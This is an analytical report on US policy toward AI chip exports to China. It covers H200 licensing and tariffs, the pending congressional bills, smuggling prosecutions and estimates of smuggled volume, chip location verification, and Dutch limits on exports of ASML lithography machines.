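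The H100's slower memory puts it outside both bands. BIS could license it for China and the government would collect nothing under this tariff.

Imports for most American uses, including research, startups and public agencies, are exempt from the duty. Data centers are exempt if they add more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, and smaller ones have to qualify under another exemption. A company that imports H200s, builds them into servers in Texas and sells the servers to Germany has to pay the duty. Gibson Dunn warns that this discourages server manufacturing in the United States, because a factory abroad can supply the same customer duty-free.

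The proclamation justifies the duty by citing America's dependence on imported chips. This justification fits poorly, because the duty falls mainly on chips that are re-exported. Mondaq (2026) describes the tariff as essentially carrying out Trump's post. The companies that pay it have little reason to sue, since they would probably get no license without it.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If all of those chips were H200s, and Nvidia declared them at the price its customers paid, the duty was $600 million. The duty could be lower if either assumption is wrong, but it is probably far above the roughly $9 million that the 15% arrangement for the H20 would have produced.

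### The licensing records

Companies' license applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the H200 and MI325X records under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of May 11, 2026, which is 26% of the request and about 42,000 chips per application.

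The largest named buyers appear in Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, and in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026):

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | about 150,000 | Not among the four that the committee named |
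| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 99,780 | Not among the four that the committee named |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | Yes |
| Other buyers | about 358,000 | Not among the four that the committee named |

The four listed companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Commerce replied that it was following the January rule, which it said adds significant national security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

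The approvals do not by themselves break the January rule. The rule relies on BIS's own definitions of military users, which a company on the Pentagon's list may not meet, and that list mainly affects defense contracting. Still, BIS was licensing powerful chips to companies that the Pentagon had publicly tied to China's military, and the rule did not require BIS to explain why. Nvidia's applications also named two companies that Mast calls smuggling fronts.

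AMD had approval to sell about 75,000 chips each to ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi. Those 225,000 chips would comply with the 50% cap only if AMD had already shipped at least 450,000 MI325Xs to customers in the United States. That is a lot for a chip that sold less than Nvidia's, so the approved sales may exceed the cap. Congress could check by asking AMD for its US total.

### From approval to delivery

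The records list the approvals for these buyers as "not shipped". Outlook India reported that by May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 and none had received any. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026) reports that BIS was still adding licensed buyers at that point (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

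The main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. Within days of the January rule, Gibson Dunn cited reports that Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases and perhaps stopping chips at the border. The authorities later loosened this policy without dropping it. According to a report by The Information, cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

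ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. By then China was approving imports case by case, as the United States was doing for exports, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, which in practice meant Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there do not fall under the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers abroad.

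Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of each server.

That many had accumulated there by early November, two unnamed people told Reuters, according to CNA. One source said several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

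The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the others. If AMD's approved total was at least 225,000, BIS had approved at most about 655,000 Nvidia chips by May 11, so nearly all of them would have to be in Hong Kong unless BIS approved many more afterward. Because Kessler had counted very few in July, most would have had to arrive within four months. Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion also seem too low, since they would come to $4,000 per chip, about a third of the price that Chinese companies agreed to pay for the much weaker H20. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed.

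Even the $2.4 billion exceeded Nvidia's August forecast of no revenue from data center processors in China for the quarter. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), this sum covers all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200. Nvidia then stopped shipping them. In its November 17 announcement and its later statement on the House records, Nvidia did not say whether the halt was permanent. It is unclear what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong.

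### How much computing power is at stake

The approved chips have a combined TPP of 15 billion to 17 billion, depending on how many are MI325Xs. That equals the TPP of 950,000 to 1.08 million H100s. The table converts the other numbers in the dispute the same way, counting each H200 as one H100.

| | Chips | H100 equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 to 4.5 million |
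| Approved by May 11, 2026 | 879,868 | 950,000 to 1.08 million |
| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling | under 200,000 | under 200,000 |
| Reported deliveries to one large company | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The roughly one million H20s in China in April 2025 had the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s. The approved chips would have added more than six times that amount, or about nineteen times the TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India by default.

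With 10,000 H200s, a company could finish the example training run from the first section in about 18 days. With the 75,000 that BIS approved for Alibaba, it could finish in two and a half days, or train a model needing ten times as much computing in under a month. The US therefore approved enough H200s for a cluster that could support a leading developer, but China let in only enough for a useful research cluster.

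### The case for selling

Supporters of licensed sales argue that Chinese companies will buy AI chips anyway, and that the United States is better off if they buy American ones. While lobbying for the change, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Mast himself defended the policy in December 2025 as a strategy to increase US market share and widen the American lead, according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*.

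Selling Nvidia chips to China holds back Huawei mostly through software. Engineers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, which Chinese companies prefer to domestic alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Moving a large body of code to another chip is slow and expensive. As long as Chinese engineers write for CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next chip and fewer users to find faults in its software.

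This argument depends on each H200 replacing a Huawei sale, but the evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. CNA reports that in late October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Such prices mean buyers want far more computing power than they can get. Huawei can therefore sell everything it makes, whether or not it could fill the gap itself, and an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power.

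Beijing's instructions weaken the argument further. Officials reserved H200s for training and steered inference to Chinese processors, which protected demand for domestic chips while bringing in American ones for the work that domestic chips do worst. The United States would be supplying what China lacks, with little effect on Huawei's orders.

Chinese companies also seem to be staying with Nvidia even without the licensed chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with export rules, for more than $35 billion. If the licensed sales are meant to keep Chinese engineers on CUDA, these cards may do that with much less computing power per chip. Their combined computing power would still be substantial, since 3 million cards just under the 4,800 TPP limit would have about 14 billion TPP.

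Supporters have a better argument that BIS learns the buyer, the number of chips and the intended remote users through licensing, which it does not learn about smuggled chips. That advantage depends on Chinese buyers reporting honestly, and it disappears if they can fill most of their needs elsewhere.

### The case against

Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the objection with the firmest basis in law. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* describes a December 2025 letter in which they quoted the Export Control Reform Act's policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They added that the Justice Department had recently called the H200 "integral to modern military applications". The US government would be prosecuting smugglers for moving a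 chip that it was also licensing. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a license can attach conditions that a smuggler ignores, but they are hard to defend together if the chip itself is the danger.

The military concern is that the Chinese armed forces could use licensed H200s, although the published records contain no evidence that they have. Those records list buyers but not how the chips are used. Alibaba and Tencent run large public clouds, so a military research institute could rent capacity through an ordinary company, and BIS would depend on the cloud provider to notice.

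When the H20 returned to the market in July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued that Washington should compare a chip with the best one China can make in large numbers, not with the best American chip. Under that test, the H200 would not qualify for approval just because it is a generation old. The comparison would also have to include volume, because a modest chip in large quantities can matter more than an excellent one that China can barely produce. The January rule instead sets fixed performance limits and a quantity limit that depends on how many chips Americans have bought.

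The licenses also seem inconsistent with BIS's November limit of 12 million TPP for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. The 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for Alibaba have a combined TPP of about 1.2 billion, a hundred times that limit. BIS could answer that it reviewed Alibaba's application and would review the data center's too. Still, the approvals suggest that until May it was willing to let a large Chinese company have a cluster of that size.

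The evidence so far favors the critics, mainly because Chinese demand exceeds supply. Their worst fears did not come true in 2026, but US policy had little to do with that. The Chinese government refused most of the sales the US had approved, and it could reverse that decision faster than Congress could change the law.

### The bills in Congress

The 2025 defense bill nearly included the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it. The January rule's requirement to serve US customers first is a milder version of the same idea.

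Three new bills have advanced further. In July 2026 senators added the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to their version of the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House version had no comparable provisions. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott became the last of the committee and party leaders to agree to include all three in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law if they stay in it. As of December 5, both chambers still had to vote.

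The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would mostly write existing policy into law. BIS could still license the H200. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, which could show whether a licensed H200 had left its declared site. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines.

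As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would also require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could block a license with a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January. Eastland reports that the three bills changed little in the final negotiations, so congressional review may have survived. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, so it is a weak check on licenses that the president supports. The advance notice might matter more, because members would learn of approvals like the 21 in the House records before any chips left the country.

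## Smuggling and diversion through third countries

China let in few of the H200s Washington had licensed, but restricted Nvidia chips had already been reaching the mainland without licenses for years. Diversion means illegally rerouting a controlled chip to a buyer who could not have obtained a license. Unlike renting computing power abroad, it brings the chips themselves into China.

US court records describe a similar pattern in case after case. A company that looks legitimate orders servers and names itself or another firm as the end user. The servers go to a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, where exports did not need a license at the time, and a logistics company sends them on to China. The paperwork can look valid when the goods leave the United States, so officials have little reason to stop them. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*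 (2026) points out, so sellers there can trade fairly openly.

Investigators sometimes intercept shipments. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and three months later an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. More often, investigators reconstruct old shipments from bank records, emails and participants' testimony, so catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales.

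### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to it: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The indictment alleges that the three men had an unnamed company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. That sum covers everything the company bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted goods. The indictment says most of the servers went to China but gives a dollar value only for late April to mid-May 2025, when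 at least $510 million worth went there.

Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. They also say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others swapping serial-number labels before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

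Sun pleaded guilty on November 12, 2026. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still a fugitive. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). EconoTimes has since given Liaw's next court date as May 3, 2027.

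Super Micro's board announced in August that its investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no diversion, although the scheme was already running then if the indictment is right. The company has received a federal grand jury subpoena. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given the ministry's investigators only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

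### Other prosecutions

Prosecutors say the first conviction came in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty along with his company, Hao Global, which had been inactive for a decade before it began buying Nvidia H100s and H200s in October 2024. The company received more than $50 million in wire transfers with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

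The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces charges against four people in a Florida case in which the alleged buyer was a real estate company that had never completed a property deal. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that another three people tried to buy chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand.

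The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the largest of these later cases. Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, allegedly declared servers for customers in Malaysia and Singapore and had freight companies send them on to China. One packing list showed 27 servers with H100 chips going to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say that soon afterward an associate emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

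| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | $160.8 million bought or sought; about $50 million reached China | Guilty pleas |
| Two other men, Houston | More than $30 million seized | Charged; judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
| Real estate company, Florida | 400 A100 chips | Four people charged |
| Route through Thailand | Millions of dollars of chips sought | Three people charged |
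| Super Micro-linked | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | More than $300 million alleged | Owner arrested October 1, 2026 |
| Singapore | $390 million of servers | Three people charged with fraud in 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

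The H200 licensing policy has complicated one of these prosecutions. Hours after the Justice Department made the Houston charges public, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Defense lawyers for one of the two men still facing trial argued that Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not. Prosecutors answered that nobody had a license when the alleged shipments took place. That seems right, since a later change of policy does not license an earlier sale.

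### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, is the largest suspected diversion case that has not led to charges. According to Bloomberg's review of trade records, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, and the suspicion rests largely on the difference of about 50,000.

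Some of those chips may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed also rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Renting to a Chinese customer was different from shipping it the hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but it had announced no charges when the two departments described these events in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

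On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. A finding of risk requires much less proof than a conviction. One of the six is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

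The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. Chris McGuire, the former US official, argued that it would have essentially no effect because BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the worldwide rule for advanced chips already covers those made in Taiwan. Because of the listing, BIS will also presume denial of applications from Singapore that it would otherwise have weighed case by case. McGuire's point therefore matters mainly for weaker chips.

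The timing of the listing raised doubts about how firmly Washington enforces its rules. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him hours before BIS posted the listing, after Trump assured it that Huang's return posed no security threat. The Justice Department was still investigating at the time. Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee export compliance, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

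### How many chips reached China

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, at first thought the problem was small. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or possibly a few thousand.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The median, about 140,000, was far higher than CNAS's previous estimate. The researchers modeled two routes, one through shell companies that re-export small batches and another through cloud companies that buy large volumes and pass some on. They ran the model many times, varying the assumed number of such companies and the size of their orders.

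CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may have exaggerated their stock or advertised chips they did not hold.

The research group Epoch AI published a broader estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate was that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s in processing speed had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

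Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. On the export side, it added up a dozen reported cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled them up for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 H100 equivalents in those cases really reached China, the total would be 600,000 if the cases were 25% of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they were 10%, and under 190,000 if they were 80%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

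One estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers and 1,500 chips each, the total is about 113,000, but it falls below 8,000 at the bottom of both ranges and reaches 1.8 million at the top.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made another estimate by extending the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI compares all three, with 90% ranges:

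| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The three estimates share sources, which weakens their agreement as evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for Chinese sellers, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

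Two cases also account for 89% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI lists as allegedly smuggled. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. The Super Micro case has not gone before a jury, and prosecutors have not charged anyone in the Megaspeed case. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by setting its low estimate for Megaspeed at zero.

New cases keep turning up. The Earthmade charges came five months after Epoch AI published. One order of 27 servers cost $7.6 million. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. That would add only 3% to the list, but it confirms that the list was incomplete. The total is likely in the hundreds of thousands, but the evidence is insufficient to tell whether it is nearer 300,000 or a million.

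### Chinese military buyers

Chinese military bodies publish some of their purchasing notices, and a few have named Nvidia chips. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 24 contracts that military units and state defense companies awarded in 2020, before the October 2022 controls. Nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify were American designs. In January 2024 Reuters reported on later tenders, including one for three A100s from a military body in Wuxi and another for a single H100. Both chips needed an export license by then.

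The tender notices are good evidence that the military wants these chips but poor evidence of how many it has, because a tender doesn't show that anyone delivered them. Four chips are also far too few to train a large model. Smuggling cases add little evidence. The Los Angeles Times reports an allegation that Earthmade sold servers to the Chinese government, but the Houston prosecutors would not speculate about whether foreign governments were involved or what buyers did with the chips.

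### More inspectors and stricter customer checks

CNAS attributes weak enforcement partly to underfunding. It calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement. It urged Congress to raise the bureau's whole budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for fiscal year 2026. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, modeled on those the US securities regulator pays. Rewards could work well because schemes of this size need many people who know about them.

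Between Trump's return to office and November 2026, the US government charged 17 people in six investigations. But prosecution is slow. Super Micro's alleged shipments began in 2024, and the first trial will not start until 2027.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, would make sellers and shippers more responsible for preventing smuggling. It recommends certified distributors, preapproved logistics companies and digital shipping documents that are harder to forge. These measures would help more against a shell company like Hao Global than in a case where a senior insider at the manufacturer vouches for the customer, as prosecutors say happened at Super Micro. The alleged replicas suggest that inspectors may learn very little by counting servers without switching them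 on.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Verifying chips' locations would make it much harder to replace them with replicas. CNAS recommends software that lets owners show their chips are outside China. In one method, a trusted computer sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

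Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, which customers can choose to use, according to Reuters, but a smuggler would decline it. The Chip Security Act, part of the pending defense bill, would require tracking or inventory monitoring, as well as reports of diversion. Inventory monitoring would be much weaker than tracking if it meant counting servers, as the Super Micro audit suggests.

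Nvidia opposes compulsory verification and has argued that back doors and remote off-switches in chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. It also worries about sales, because talk of tracking has already made Beijing suspicious of the H20. Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling and joked that a two-ton Nvidia system would not fit in a backpack. His supporters say that Nvidia may have had no verified evidence and cannot follow every product after a sale.

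The security objection is reasonable against an off-switch but weaker against a location check, which need not control the chip. The claim that there was no evidence of diversion is also outdated, given the indictments.

Verification can't show why a chip has stopped responding. Its owner may have disconnected it, or it may have been stolen, put in storage or cut off by a broken network, so somebody has to investigate. Verification would also miss Chinese companies that rent chips legally located abroad, and it could do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably in China already.

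## Dutch limits on the machines that make chips

Smuggled, rented and licensed Nvidia chips all come from factories outside mainland China. Chinese companies can also order processors from Chinese factories, whose output depends heavily on machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands. Dutch and EU rules determine which of these machines ASML can sell to China, and the US Congress may soon impose stricter limits.

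### What a lithography machine does

Factories build chips in dozens of patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects light onto it through a mask that carries the pattern. Other machines then wash away part of the film, etch the material underneath and clean the wafer for the next layer.

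Smaller features let a designer fit more transistors on a chip. The smallest feature a machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the optics can spread and focus that light. The Dutch regulation uses this formula:

Minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are called immersion machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They use light of 193 nanometers, and the water raises their numerical aperture to 1.35, which gives a minimum feature of about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a standard aperture of only 0.33, but their light of 13.5 nanometers gives a minimum feature of about 10 nanometers.

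ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and makes most DUV machines, which Nikon and Canon in Japan also sell. Chinese industry can build about five DUV machines a year, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*, while China had imported 343 from ASML by early 2026. If the Dutch government refuses an export, a Chinese factory therefore has few alternatives. Lithography machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips, because they weigh many tons and need specialists to install and maintain them.

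### Making fine patterns without EUV

Suppose a layer needs parallel lines 40 nanometers apart, measured from center to center. An EUV machine can print the layer in one exposure, but a DUV immersion machine can't print lines less than 72 nanometers apart. With a DUV machine, the factory can put every second line on one mask and the rest on another, so that the lines on each mask are 80 nanometers apart, and expose the wafer twice. Even finer patterns take three or four exposures. Each exposure usually needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, which adds time and cost.

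The second set of lines also has to land exactly between the lines of the first. Engineers call the accuracy of this placement overlay. If a machine can misplace each pattern by 1.5 nanometers, two patterns can be misaligned by up to 3 nanometers, or 15% of the 20-nanometer gap. With an overlay of 2.4 nanometers, they can be misaligned by up to 4.8 nanometers, or 24% of the gap. A machine with poor overlay may therefore print fine single patterns but be useless for repeated exposure.

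The extra exposures also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If 20 layers of a chip are fine enough to need EUV, a DUV machine needs four exposures for each of them instead of one, and every exposure ruins 1% of the chips, then about 82% of chips made with EUV would work (0.99²⁰), compared with about 45% of those made with DUV (0.99⁸⁰). A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, so it would produce about 49 working chips with EUV and 27 with DUV.

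| | EUV | DUV immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for the 20 fine layers | 20 | 80 |
| Yield | 82% | 45% |
| Working chips per wafer | 49 | 27 |
| Exposures per 1,000 working chips | about 410 | about 2,980 |

The DUV factory needs about seven times as many exposures for each working chip, though its machines partly make up for this by exposing wafers faster than EUV machines do. The 1% loss is an assumption, but it gives yields close to the industry estimates in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), which are about 40% for advanced chips made with older lithography tools, compared with the usual 80%.

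Without EUV, yield falls most for large chips. A chip with twice the area is exposed to twice as many defects, so its yield in this example would be 67% with EUV and 20% with DUV. AI accelerators are among the largest chips made, so a lack of EUV reduces their yield more than that of phone processors. Designers can recover some of the loss by switching off faulty parts of a chip and selling it as a slower model.

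Repeated exposure does work, though. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses it to make Huawei's AI processors, and VietTimes reports that the memory maker CXMT began mass-producing a fifth generation of memory chips with the same method in September 2026. The method probably has a limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

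### Three limits and the machines they cover

The Dutch rules for DUV machines combine wavelength, feature size and overlay. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the September 2024 version of the regulation in the government gazette, covers a machine that meets all three of these conditions:

- Its light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers or more.
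- Its minimum feature size is 45 nanometers or less.
- Its overlay is 2.40 nanometers or less, measured between two patterns that the same machine has printed.

The feature-size limit separates immersion machines from "dry" ones, which have air between the lens and the wafer. A lens in air can't have a numerical aperture above 1, so the formula never gives a dry machine a value below 48 nanometers. If the formula used a factor of 0.35 instead of 0.25, an immersion machine would come out at 50 nanometers and fall outside the control.

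The overlay limit separates newer immersion machines from older ones. The regulation has two bands, one up to 1.50 nanometers and the other from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometers. The bands correspond to the models ASML has named in its announcements.

| Machine | Minimum feature | Overlay | Export rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | About 10 nm | Not a test for EUV | EU list; no sales to China |
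| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 36 nm | 1.50 nm or less | EU list, after a Dutch control from September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 36 nm | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch list since September 2024 |
| Older immersion models | 36 nm | Above 2.40 nm | On neither list |
| Dry DUV | More than 48 nm | Any | Not covered by these limits |

### How the controls grew

The Netherlands first stopped an EUV sale to China in 2019. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by Amuse on X, the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale directly. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export license lapse, and the machine never shipped. Chinese factories turned to DUV machines, which they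 could still buy freely.

In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would also control the "most advanced" immersion machines, without defining the term. ASML interpreted it as the NXT:2000i and later models in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023). The company expected no material effect on its finances and said that less advanced machines served customers making older types of chips well. The license requirement began on September 1, 2023. The regulation did not mention China, but Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported that the industry expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers.

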